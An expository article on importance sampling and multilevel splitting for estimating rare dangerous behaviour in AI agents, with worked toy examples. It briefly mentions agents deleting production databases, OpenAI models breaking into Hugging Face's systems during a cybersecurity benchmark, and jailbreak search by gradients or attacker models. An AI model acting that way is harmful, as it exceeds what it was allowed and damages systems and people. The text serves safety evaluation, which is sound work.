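# Importance sampling and multilevel splitting for estimating rare dangerous behaviour in AI systems

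## Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

Rare-event estimation uses simulation to estimate the probability of an outcome so infrequent that an ordinary number of trials will probably contain none. It has two main families of methods. Importance sampling draws trials from a distribution altered to make the outcome common, then corrects for the alteration. Multilevel splitting copies the trials that have come closest to the outcome and continues the simulation from those copies. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the first technique of this kind in 1951, for estimating how many particles get through a barrier, and engineers, chemists and financial analysts later adopted methods derived from it. In 2025 and 2026 several research groups applied such methods to language models, which write text by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution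 that depends on all the preceding text. These groups want to estimate how often a model will do something dangerous.

### The price of direct sampling

The obvious way to find out is direct sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo: run the system $n$ times under the conditions of interest, count the failures, divide by $n$. The estimate has no bias, in the sense that its average over many repetitions of the whole exercise equals the true probability $p$. The trouble is scatter. Each run is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with chance $p$, so the estimate has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and dividing its standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error:

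$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

Precision depends on the expected number of failures, $np$, and runs without a failure add almost no precision, however many there are. A relative error of 10% requires $np = 100$, or $100/p$ runs. That is 100,000 runs for a one-in-a-thousand failure and 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

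Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that reliably measuring a one-in-100,000 event takes around a million samples. That is somewhat lenient, because a million samples would contain ten failures on average, for a relative error of about 32%. This is enough to fix the order of magnitude but too imprecise to compare two similar versions of a model. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) needed more precise estimates for *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark with known rates. They drew 50 million responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for each of 20 prompts, so that a one-in-100,000 behaviour would appear about 500 times, and kept only combinations of prompt and behaviour with at least 500 hits. This held the relative error under 5%, since $1/\sqrt{500}$ is about 4.5%. Collecting a billion responses was feasible because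 the model is tiny, every response stopped at 50 tokens, and a simple text-pattern search labelled them. By comparison, if a single run took one minute of machine time, 100 million runs would take about 190 machine-years.

With fewer than $1/p$ runs, ordinary testing can only give an estimate of the failure rate $p$ that is either zero or too high. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and each test has 1,000 runs. About 999 out of 1,000 such tests will find no failures and give an estimate of zero. The remaining one will find a failure and give an estimate of one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. These estimates average out to the true rate because the method is unbiased, but no single test gives an estimate close to it.

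A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After $n$ clean runs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 1,000 clean runs bound the rate below about 0.3%, which is compatible with a system that never fails and also with one that fails once in 400 runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

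### Why small rates matter

A bound of 0.3% might satisfy the maker of a product with a few hundred users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, contrast typical evaluation sets, which hold hundreds to thousands of queries, with deployed models that process billions a day. If query $i$ produces a failure with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure among $n$ queries is

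$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i),$$

which is roughly $1 - e^{-np}$ when every query carries the same small risk $p$. At one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of showing the failure at all. A million queries in deployment have a 63% chance, and ten million make it a near certainty.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (late September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each made one request a week, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 1,200 times a week. A one-in-a-billion failure would happen 1.2 times a week on average, with a 70% chance of at least one in a given week. People send far more than one message a week. Liu and colleagues use a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day (from 2025, so probably out of date), at which a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur 2,500 times a day.

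These expected counts hold even if failures come in clusters, for instance because a flawed update reaches everyone on the same afternoon, but the 70% figure assumes that the runs are independent. How much the failures matter also depends on the harm they cause. A rude reply 2,500 times a day is a nuisance. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, are concerned with an agent that deletes a production database, leaks sensitive data or makes an irreversible financial transaction, where a single occurrence may be too many.

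### Runs, reference distributions and deep states

An agent, in this sense, is a language model that takes actions as well as producing text. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, describes tools that use external software, inspect files, run commands and create or change documents over many steps without a person directing each one. Its data come from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of individual users who had sent it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

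A run of such an agent is a random sequence. The model emits an output $a_1$, say a command. The environment (a file system, a website, a user) returns a reply $e_1$. Both join the history $h$ that the model reads before it draws $a_2$, and so on to the last step $T$. The probability of one particular run, given its starting point, is a long product:

$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(e_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

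Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can compute the factors for $a_t$, but the factors for $e_t$ are usually unknown. Because of the randomness, the same agent can finish a task cleanly on one run and wipe a directory on another, so testers have to ask how often it fails rather than whether it fails.

A failure rate is defined relative to a reference distribution of inputs, users, environments and model randomness. Researchers choose this distribution differently. Yang and colleagues fix the input, so the only randomness is in the model's own output. Jones and colleagues draw queries from a distribution. They assume for their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but note that in practice the two may differ and deployment queries may be more dangerous. Xun and colleagues point out that the distribution can also include a second language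 model that plays the user.

You can't convert a rate under one of these choices into a rate under another. The billion responses in *PosteriorBench* are enough to estimate certain rates to within a few percent for 20 particular prompts, but they provide a sample of only 20 for estimating the average over everything users might type.

A yes-or-no test on a finished run defines the rare event, which is the failure whose probability $p$ we want to estimate. Yang and colleagues write the test as a function $\Phi$ that equals 1 on a failing run and 0 on any other, so $p$ is the average of $\Phi$ under the reference distribution. Their example tests whether an agent issued a combination of tool calls that deleted important data. Xun and colleagues argue that most misbehaviour worth worrying about is binary in this way, since an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. Direct sampling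 is wasteful partly because a run that came within one command of failure scores 0, the same as a run in which nothing went wrong.

Danger can also lie in a deep state, a condition of the agent's context, memory, files and tools that arises only after many steps. Examples might be a notes file that contains a wrong assumption from two hundred steps earlier, a context window crowded with failed attempts at the same subtask, or a password that an earlier script left in the working folder. Some products now run long enough for such states to form over weeks. In December 2026, OpenAI extended to more subscribers an assistant that takes on continuing responsibilities and learns about its owner (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The assistant has its own virtual computer and draws on previous conversations, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation*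 (2026).

Deep states raise the compute needed for direct sampling, because each of the $100/p$ runs must be long enough to reach them. Starting the test in the dangerous state allows shorter runs, but it measures only how often the agent fails from that state. Suppose an agent reaches some bad state in one run out of 10,000 and fails from there one time in 100, so that the overall rate by this route is one in a million. A tester who builds the bad state by hand can measure the one-in-100 rate with about 10,000 short runs. The tester still doesn't know how often the agent reaches the state, and without that the overall rate could be anything up to 1%. The hand-built state may also differ from the ones the agent would get itself into.

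### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

That shortcut is a mild version of red teaming, in which people or automated methods deliberately search for inputs or situations that make a system misbehave. Some methods use gradients (the directions in which small changes most affect the model's output) to construct a string of text that gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Others have one language model rewrite its attacks on another until one works. Yang and colleagues describe both kinds and observe that finding an input that causes a failure does not by itself establish how often the failure occurs.

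A search for failures can't by itself show how often they occur in ordinary use, because it changes which inputs are drawn without recording by how much. If a red team gets 40 failures in 100 attempts, the 40% reflects the red team's skill at least as much as the model. Ordinary users might produce inputs like those once in a thousand conversations or once in a trillion, and the red team would see the same 40 failures in either case. Turning them into a rate would require knowing, for each failing run, its probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the search. Importance sampling records this ratio, called the importance weight, and uses it to estimate the failure rate.

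Xun and colleagues open with a case in which OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on a cybersecurity benchmark. The incident shows that such break-ins can happen. Estimating how often they happen would also require the number of comparable runs without a break-in, and some agreement on which runs count as comparable.

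Red teaming is still valuable because a developer who wants to fix a model needs examples of the failure, and a probability of one in a million doesn't show what to fix. But deciding whether a remaining risk is tolerable, or where to place limited human supervision, requires the failure rate. Direct sampling provides both when it works. Unlike a red team's collection, the failures it finds are a representative sample of those that would occur under the reference distribution. However, at a failure rate of $p$, it takes $1/p$ runs on average to find each one.

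### A toy agent

A case simple enough to solve exactly makes the arithmetic concrete. An agent takes 20 steps. At each step it has a 1% chance of a slip, independently of the others, and the run counts as a failure if it contains five slips or more. The probability comes from the binomial formula:

$$p = \sum_{k=5}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{20-k} \approx 1.37 \times 10^{-6}.$$

| Slips in the run | Expected number per million runs |
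|---|---|
| 0 | 817,907 |
| 1 | 165,234 |
| 2 | 15,856 |
| 3 | 961 |
| 4 | 41 |
| 5 or more (failure) | 1.4 |

Direct sampling would produce about one failure in 731,000 runs. Estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% would take about 73 million runs, or nearly 1.5 billion steps. A test of 1,000 runs would show no failures 99.9% of the time. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is correct but about 2,200 times the real rate.

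The toy example is easier to analyse than any real agent. Its steps are independent, whereas a real agent reads its own earlier mistakes and may compound them. Every probability in it is known, and the number of slips so far and the number of steps remaining together determine how close a run is to failure. We can therefore check an estimator against the right answer. Yang and colleagues note that this check is hard for real models, where the only independent way to measure a very small probability is to do an enormous number of ordinary runs.

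Some intermediate states make failure much more likely. A run that has slipped exactly four times after 12 steps has a 7.7% chance of failing, about 56,000 times the chance at the start. Direct sampling needs about 219,000 runs on average to reach that state once, and then simulates the remaining eight steps only once. In 92% of cases, no further slip occurs and the run is counted as a non-failure.

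## Importance sampling: skew the draws, then reweight

Importance sampling avoids most of this waste by drawing runs from an altered distribution, called the proposal. An outcome that is twice as likely under the proposal as under the reference distribution gets half the weight (Hesterberg, 1995, *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*).

### The estimator

Write $P(x)$ for the probability of a run $x$ under the reference distribution and $Q(x)$ for its probability under the proposal. The failure probability is a sum over all possible runs, and multiplying and dividing each term by $Q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

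$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,\Phi(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\Phi(x).$$

The right-hand side is the average of $w(x)\,\Phi(x)$ over runs from $Q$, where $w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$ is the importance weight. So the tester draws $n$ runs from $Q$ and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\Phi(x_i).$$

This estimator is unbiased for any $n$, because each term has expected value $p$. This requires only that the proposal satisfy a coverage condition, $Q(x) > 0$ for every failing run the reference distribution can produce. If $Q$ gives zero probability to some of these failures, the estimate converges to the probability of the others, and nothing in the sample shows that any are missing.

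For an agent, the weight $w$ is a ratio of two long products, with one factor per step. If the proposal changes only the model's choices, the unknown probabilities of the environment's replies appear in both products and cancel. The model's factors remain, and their ratio can vary enormously over thousands of tokens.

Some versions of importance sampling divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. Testers need this when they know $P/Q$ only up to a constant, but it works poorly for rare events. Hesterberg estimated a 1% tail probability of a normal distribution from 40 draws, with the proposal centred on the threshold. Dividing by the sum of the weights gave about 60 times the mean squared error of dividing by $n$, and did worse than direct sampling. The sum includes the weights of draws that missed the tail, and the variation in those weights dominates the error.

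### The ideal proposal

The variance of $\hat p$ is $\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x Q(x)\,w(x)^2\,\Phi(x) - p^2\right)$. Since $Q(x)\,w(x) = P(x)$, the sum equals $p\,\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the average weight of a failure as failures occur under the reference distribution. The relative error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\bar w}{p} - 1\right)}.$$

Under direct sampling every weight is 1, which gives the formula from the previous section. A better proposal lowers $\bar w$, which it can only do by making ordinary failures more common, not exotic ones.

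The lowest possible value of $\bar w$ is $p$, at which the error is zero. This happens when the proposal is the reference distribution conditioned on failure, $P(x)\,\Phi(x)/p$. Every run from it fails and has a weight of exactly $p$, so one run gives the answer. But its formula contains $p$, which the tester is trying to estimate. Sampling from it by running the system normally and keeping the failures takes an average of $1/p$ runs per draw, the same as before.

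For the toy agent, the ideal proposal multiplies the usual 1% slip chance at each step by the factor by which a slip would raise the run's chance of eventually failing. The slip chance becomes 25.1% at the first step, 12.9% for a run with four slips after 12 steps, and 1% again after the fifth slip, because the run has then already failed. Computing those factors requires the chance of failure from every state the run can reach, including the starting state, where it is $p$.

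### The toy agent at a 25% slip rate

A cruder proposal raises the slip rate to 25% at every step, whatever has happened so far. A run with $k$ slips then has weight

$$w_k = \left(\frac{0.01}{0.25}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.99}{0.75}\right)^{20-k}.$$

A run with $k = 5$ slips has a weight of 6.6 in a million, and each further slip divides the weight by 33. About 59% of runs fail under the skewed distribution. The average weight of failures under the original distribution is $4.7p$, so a relative error of 10% takes $(4.7 - 1)/0.1^2 = 370$ runs, compared with 73 million for direct sampling.

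Only about 75 of the 370 runs have exactly five slips, but they supply 97% of the estimate. The other 140 or so failures have six or more slips, which is so rare at the true slip rate that their weights are tiny.

### Finding a good proposal

The jump from 1% to 25% is an example of exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each run by $e^{\theta s(x)}$, where $s(x)$ is some quantity that grows as failure gets closer, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

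$$Q_\theta(x) = \frac{P(x)\,e^{\theta s(x)}}{M(\theta)}, \qquad w(x) = M(\theta)\,e^{-\theta s(x)}.$$

Here $M(\theta)$ is the average of $e^{\theta s(x)}$ under the reference distribution. In the toy case, $s$ is the number of slips and $e^\theta = 33$, which turns slip odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 1 to 3. A natural choice of $\theta$ puts the average run at the edge of failure. This one does so, since 20 steps with a 25% chance of a slip at each give an average of five slips. Tilting is convenient when $M(\theta)$ has a formula, as it does for sums of independent quantities.

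When nobody can work out the right tilt on paper, the cross-entropy method finds one by trial. Reuven Rubinstein introduced it in 1997, and De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give the standard account. It picks, from a family of proposals $Q_\theta$, the member closest to the ideal one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_x P_{\text{fail}}(x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{fail}}(x)}{Q_\theta(x)},$$

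where $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the reference distribution conditioned on failure. $D$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $Q_\theta$ neglects runs that $P_{\text{fail}}$ makes likely.

Estimating $D$ requires some failures, and at first there are none. The method gets round this by starting with an easier target and tightening it. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) sets out the loop, which needs a score $S(x)$ that reaches some level $\gamma$ exactly when the run fails:

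1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal $Q_{\theta_t}$, which at the start is usually the reference distribution itself.
2. Sort the runs by score and set a temporary threshold $\gamma_t$ that only the top fraction, say 10%, reach. If that would put the threshold above $\gamma$, use $\gamma$.
3. Weight each run that reaches the threshold by $P(x)/Q_{\theta_t}(x)$, and choose the next parameter $\theta_{t+1}$ to maximise the weighted sum of $\ln Q_\theta(x)$ over those runs.
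4. Repeat until the threshold equals $\gamma$, then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute $\hat p$ from it.

For the toy agent, the new slip rate in step 3 is the weighted average number of slips among the top runs, divided by 20. With large batches and a 10% cut, the threshold rises from one slip to two, four and then five over four rounds, and the slip rate rises from 1% to 5.5%, 10.3%, 20.2% and finally 25.1%. Direct sampling would have needed millions of runs to find this last proposal.

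### How many runs a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that estimating a rare event's probability to within a small relative error takes roughly $e^{D}$ runs, where $D$ is the same divergence. When $t$ is large compared with the scatter of the log-weights of natural failures, $e^{D+t}$ runs give a small expected relative error, while $e^{D-t}$ runs almost always give an estimate that is too low.

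Direct sampling uses the proposal $Q = P$. Every failing run then has $P_{\text{fail}}(x)/P(x) = 1/p$, so $D = -\ln p$ and $e^D = 1/p$, which matches the average number of runs needed to see one failure.

The result describes how the required number of runs grows, but it isn't a formula for planning how many to use. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, put numbers into a companion theorem for the version that divides by the sum of the weights, and found that a guarantee of 95% success would take more than $6.55 \times 10^{12}$ times $e^D$ runs. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find tight error bounds, and they point out that a practitioner usually can't compute $D$ because it depends on the distribution that motivated the sampling.

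Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, show how much a good proposal can reduce sampling in a case with an exact solution. They take a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions and define failure as landing beyond a flat boundary. As the boundary moves outwards and $p$ goes to zero, $e^D$ for the best normal proposal tends to about 1.5, so the number of samples needed hardly depends on how rare the failure is. But $D$ goes to infinity if the proposal's estimated direction doesn't converge on the true one as failure gets rarer. The paper leaves open whether similar reductions hold for failure regions of other shapes.

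### More failures can mean a worse estimate

Raising the slip rate to 25% worked well. If we raise it further, to 90%, practically every run of the toy agent fails.

| Slip rate in the proposal | Runs that fail | Runs with exactly five slips | Weight of a five-slip run | $e^D$ | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (direct sampling) | 1.4 in a million | 1.3 in a million | 1 | 731,000 | 73 million |
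| 25% | 59% | 20% | 0.0000066 | 4.4 | 370 |
| 50% | 99.4% | 1.5% | 0.00009 | 59 | 6,300 |
| 90% | nearly all | 9 in a trillion | 146,000 | 89 billion | 10 trillion |

The 90% proposal needs about 140,000 times as many runs as direct sampling. A typical run under it has 18 slips, and the real agent is so much less likely to produce such a run that its weight is about $10^{-33}$. The real agent's failures usually have five slips, but the proposal produces one of these only once in 109 billion draws. A tester who made a million runs would see a million failures, but about 94% of the time would estimate a failure rate below one in a trillion, when the true rate is more than a million times that.

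The estimator is still unbiased. In about one such exercise in 5,000, a single run with only six slips raises the estimate to 120 times the true value. Rarer and larger overestimates make up the rest of the average.

Counting failures is therefore a bad way to judge a proposal, because the sample needs to contain the failures that the real system would have. Beh and colleagues prove that the expected number of observed failures must grow without limit for the estimate to converge, but that this growth does not guarantee convergence. It does for direct sampling, which may be why people still count failures.

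The error bar computed from the sample doesn't help either, because with this estimator it can never exceed the estimate itself. An estimate of one in a trillion has an error bar of at most one in a trillion. Chatterjee and Diaconis show the same problem in an example where the right answer is 1. They used 100 tosses of a fair coin as the proposal for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed small up to a million draws, while the actual error was large.

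### Effective sample size

A more useful check looks at how unevenly the weight is spread. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative as the weighted ones, and the usual formula for it is

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single run comes to dominate.

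Owen's example is a software project of ten tasks that would take 15 days if everything went to plan. He gives each task a random duration and estimates the probability that the project takes more than 70 days. His first proposal quadrupled the average length of every task. With 10,000 simulated projects, the effective sample size was 4.9, and one project had 43% of the total weight. He then quadrupled the average length of only the four tasks that determine the finishing date if everything goes to plan. With 200,000 simulated projects, he estimated the probability at 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1% of the estimate and about 1,200 times less variance than direct sampling. Stretching the other six tasks had mostly added noise to the weights.

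The usual formula for effective sample size can also mislead for rare events, because it includes the weights of runs that didn't fail. At the 25% slip rate, a toy run with no slips has a weight of 258. Such runs contribute nothing to the estimate, but they dominate $\sum_i w_i^2$, so the formula gives 10,000 runs an effective sample size of about 47. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) gives a version due to Owen that multiplies each weight by the outcome, so only failures count. This version gives about 2,100 for the same runs, which fits an estimate with a 2% error much better. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the derivation of the usual formula needs so many assumptions that the formula is hard to defend even as an approximation.

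The check does catch the 90% proposal when restricted to failures, because a million runs then usually have an effective size below ten. It cannot catch a type of failure that is missing from the sample.

### Several routes to failure, and mixtures

Owen tried the cross-entropy method on two independent standard normal variables, counting it as a failure if either exceeded 6. Each does so about once in a billion draws, so failure can happen in two equally likely ways. Over ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the proposal moved towards one kind of failure and away from the other. The final estimate was about half the true value because no failures of the other kind were drawn, though any that were would have had enormous weights.

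Proposals chosen by theory can also fail. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives cases in which tilts chosen by the standard theory do worse than direct sampling, and in some of them the estimator has infinite variance. In all of these cases, the rare event can happen in more than one way. The paper's remedy is to give explicit weight to the less likely ways, which the theory neglects.

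A mixture does this by choosing at random, for each run, which of several proposals to draw from. Owen mentions an analysis of electrical grids with around 5,000 ways to fail, each of which could have its own component. Hesterberg's defensive mixture makes one of the components the reference distribution itself:

$$Q_\lambda(x) = \lambda P(x) + (1-\lambda)\,Q(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q_\lambda(x)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

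No weight can exceed $1/\lambda$, which limits how much any single run can inflate the estimate and keeps the variance to at most about $1/\lambda$ times that of direct sampling. Hesterberg generally uses a share $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

In the toy case, this protection takes few extra runs. If 10% of the draws are ordinary and the rest use the 25% slip rate, reaching a 10% error takes about 420 runs instead of 370. With the disastrous 90% slip rate, it takes about 730 million runs instead of 10 trillion. That is still ten times as many as direct sampling needs, because only the ordinary tenth of the draws is useful.

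A defensive mixture satisfies the coverage condition because every run possible under the reference distribution remains possible. But an unforeseen route to failure appears among the ordinary draws only at its natural rate. If that route has a probability of one in a million and ordinary draws make up a tenth of the sample, they will produce it about once in ten million runs.

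## Multilevel splitting: copy the runs that come closest to failure

Unlike importance sampling, multilevel splitting runs the system without changing its behaviour. It saves the runs that get part of the way to failure and continues each of them several times with fresh randomness. For example, if a run of the toy agent has four slips after 12 steps, splitting can run the last eight steps many times from that saved state.

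### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Suppose that every failing run has to pass a series of milestones, called levels, on its way. Write $B_k$ for the event that a run reaches level $k$, and let the last one, $B_m$, be failure itself. A run that reaches one level has also reached all the earlier ones, so

$$p = P(B_1)\,P(B_2 \mid B_1)\cdots P(B_m \mid B_{m-1}).$$

Six one-in-ten chances multiply to one in a million, and 1,000 runs are enough to estimate each to within about 10% of its value. The levels usually come from a score function, which gives each unfinished run a number that rises as the run gets closer to failure. A run reaches level $k$ when its score passes the $k$-th threshold.

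The simplest algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start $n$ runs from the beginning, and stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends.
2. Save the state of every run that reached the level. Their share of the $n$ runs estimates $P(B_1)$.
3. Draw $n$ new starting points at random from the saved states, so that most states get several copies.
4. Continue each copy until it reaches the next level or ends. The share that succeeds estimates the next factor.
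5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from the newly saved states until the last level, then multiply all the shares together.

For the toy agent, the obvious score is the number of slips so far, with a level at each slip from one to five.

| Level | Chance of reaching it from the level before | Expected successes in 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 slip | 0.182 | 1,821 |
| 2 slips | 0.093 | 926 |
| 3 slips | 0.060 | 595 |
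| 4 slips | 0.042 | 425 |
| 5 slips (failure) | 0.032 | 321 |

The five chances multiply to 1.37 in a million, as they should. If all the runs that enter a level are alike, the relative error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1-p_k}{p_k}},$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of reaching level $k$ from the level before. With 10,000 starts per level this comes to 9%. The same 50,000 runs under direct sampling would have a relative error of about 380%, and 93% of the time they would contain no failure at all. Splitting also takes fewer than half as many steps, because most of its starts are partway through a run.

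Runs that enter the same level can have different chances of failing, though. A run that slips at the first step has 19 steps left and a 3.4-in-100,000 chance of failing, while a run that first slips at step 17 or later can't reach five slips. Both have a score of one, so the algorithm copies them equally often. Accounting for such differences raises the error from 9% to about 13%. Direct sampling would need over 40 million runs to match that precision.

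Importance sampling did even better on this problem, with a 10% error from 370 runs at the 25% slip rate. But we could use that proposal only because we knew the slip probability at every step and could change it.

### What the method needs

To use splitting, the tester has to be able to simulate the system, save its state and resume from it, and compute a score. Every copy continues under the reference distribution, so the tester doesn't need to compute the probability of a run, which for an agent would require the probabilities of the model's tokens and of the environment's replies.

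It may seem surprising that an estimate built from so much selective copying has the right average. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2018), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, prove it for a version in which every run that enters level $k$ gets a fixed number of copies, $R_k$. Suppose ordinary runs enter level $k$ in some particular state with probability $\gamma$. Starting from $N$ runs, the expected number of copies that enter level $k$ in that state is $N R_1 \cdots R_{k-1}\,\gamma$. Every state at a level is therefore over-represented by the same known factor, on average, and dividing by that factor gives an unbiased estimate:

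$$\hat p = \frac{\text{number of failures}}{N R_1 R_2 \cdots R_{m-1}}.$$

The argument holds even if the levels are poorly chosen, as long as every failing run passes all of them. A tester can guarantee this by giving every failing run the maximum score, however harmless it looked before it failed.

### Fixed levels

Splitting began with unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project, according to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020). In Kahn and Harris's 1951 paper, each particle's score is how far it has got through the barrier. The idea was then more or less dormant until the 1990s, when chemists and network engineers took it up.

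The early versions copy trajectories partway through, when they reach levels that the tester fixes in advance. RESTART, which Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano developed in the 1990s, saves computation by ending most copies that fall back below the level where they were made. Paul Glasserman and co-authors analysed the basic scheme in 1999.

If each run is copied too few times, the population dies out before it reaches failure, and if it is copied too many times, the population and the computation grow exponentially. Lagnoux and Lezaud explain that the best choice is to space the levels so that the chance of getting from each to the next is the same, and to make as many copies as the inverse of that chance. For example, if one run in ten reaches a level, each run that reaches it should be copied ten times. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) gives a rough estimate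 of the gain, in which $m$ such levels reduce the variance relative to $p^2$ from the order of $1/p$ to the order of $p^{-1/m}$. For a one-in-a-million event and six levels, this is a reduction from a million to ten, ignoring constants and the extra work of simulating the copies.

Equal spacing requires knowing the chances beforehand. In the toy agent they drop from 18% to 3%, and a tester who did not know this could easily make three times as many copies as needed at one level and too few at another.

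### Adaptive levels

Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader removed the need to guess in 2007 by letting the runs themselves determine the levels. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, describe the version that replaces one run at a time. Each of the $N$ runs in the population is called a walker:

1. Run all $N$ walkers until each one fails or ends safely.
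2. Record the highest score that each walker reached at any point.
3. Discard the walker with the lowest such score, $z$.
4. Pick one of the others at random, copy its history up to the moment when it first went above $z$, and continue the copy from there with fresh randomness.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every walker has failed.

Each replacement removes the $1/N$ of the population furthest from failure, so after $J$ replacements the estimated probability of failure is $(1-1/N)^J$. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability takes about $13.8N$ replacements.

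To go back to the moment when a walker first passed $z$, the tester must have kept its state at every step or be able to recreate it. In a system that moves in steps, several walkers can have exactly the same highest score, and with a score such as the number of slips, this would happen all the time. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, show that the algorithm then has to discard all the tied walkers and multiply the estimate by the fraction that remains. When they discarded only one of the tied walkers, an event with a probability of 1.2 in ten billion was estimated at 1.4 in a trillion, about 86 times too low. If all the walkers tie before they have failed, the population is extinct and the estimate is zero. These zeros have to stay in the average, since leaving them out would make it too high.

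### Fixed inputs moved by a Markov chain

Some problems have no trajectory to copy midway. For example, an engineer may have a formula for the stress in a bridge as a function of random loads and material strengths, all drawn at the start. Copying a promising input would only reproduce the same stress, so subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001, makes random changes to the copies. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats subset simulation as part of the same family of methods as Cérou and Guyader's adaptive splitting.

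*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to image classifiers and a collision-avoidance network. In each round, the algorithm scores a batch of inputs, keeps the top fraction, and duplicates the survivors until the batch is full again. It then puts each duplicate through a series of small random changes, rejecting any change that takes the score below the current level. It accepts other changes with a probability, given by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, that depends on how likely the new input is under the reference distribution compared with the old one. These changes form a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current input. Accepting and rejecting changes this way keeps the inputs distributed according to the reference distribution, restricted to inputs that score above the level.

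This is an exception to the claim that splitting needs no probabilities, because the Metropolis–Hastings rule uses the ratio of two inputs' probabilities, though these need only be known up to a constant factor. Webb and colleagues still preferred this method to the cross-entropy method because importance sampling works poorly on inputs with many dimensions. An adaptive algorithm would keep raising its level forever if the failure were impossible, so they also made theirs stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

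### Weighted ensembles

Another variant attaches an explicit probability weight to each walker. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced it in 1996 for simulating molecules, under the name weighted ensemble. The $N$ walkers begin with a weight of $1/N$ each. The tester divides the possible states into bins, usually by score, and pauses the simulation at regular intervals to even out the number of walkers per bin:

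- In a bin with too few walkers, one of them splits into several, which share its weight equally. A walker of weight 0.010 might become five of weight 0.002.
- In a bin with too many, walkers merge. Two with weights 0.001 and 0.003 become one with weight 0.004, and a random draw decides which state it takes, with odds of one to three.

The total weight stays at 1, and the estimated failure probability is the total weight of the walkers that have failed. Merging keeps ordinary states from using most of the compute, and splitting puts many low-weight walkers in the rare states. *Analysis and optimization of weighted ensemble sampling* (Aristoff, 2016) proves that this estimate is unbiased even if the bins change during the simulation.

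Because the pauses come at set times, the simulation doesn't have to detect exactly when a walker crosses a level. The choice of bins still strongly affects the variance, and *Optimizing weighted ensemble sampling of steady states* (2018) notes that most users choose them ad hoc. In a two-dimensional model problem in *Weighted ensemble* (2022), a review of the mathematics, bins based on the average time needed to reach the target did significantly better than bins based on geometric distance from it.

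### The best score

Every version of splitting treats walkers with the same score as interchangeable, and copies one or the other by chance. This does no harm if they are equally likely to fail in the end. The ideal score is therefore the eventual-failure probability,

$$h(x) = P(\text{the run ends in failure} \mid \text{it is now in state } x),$$

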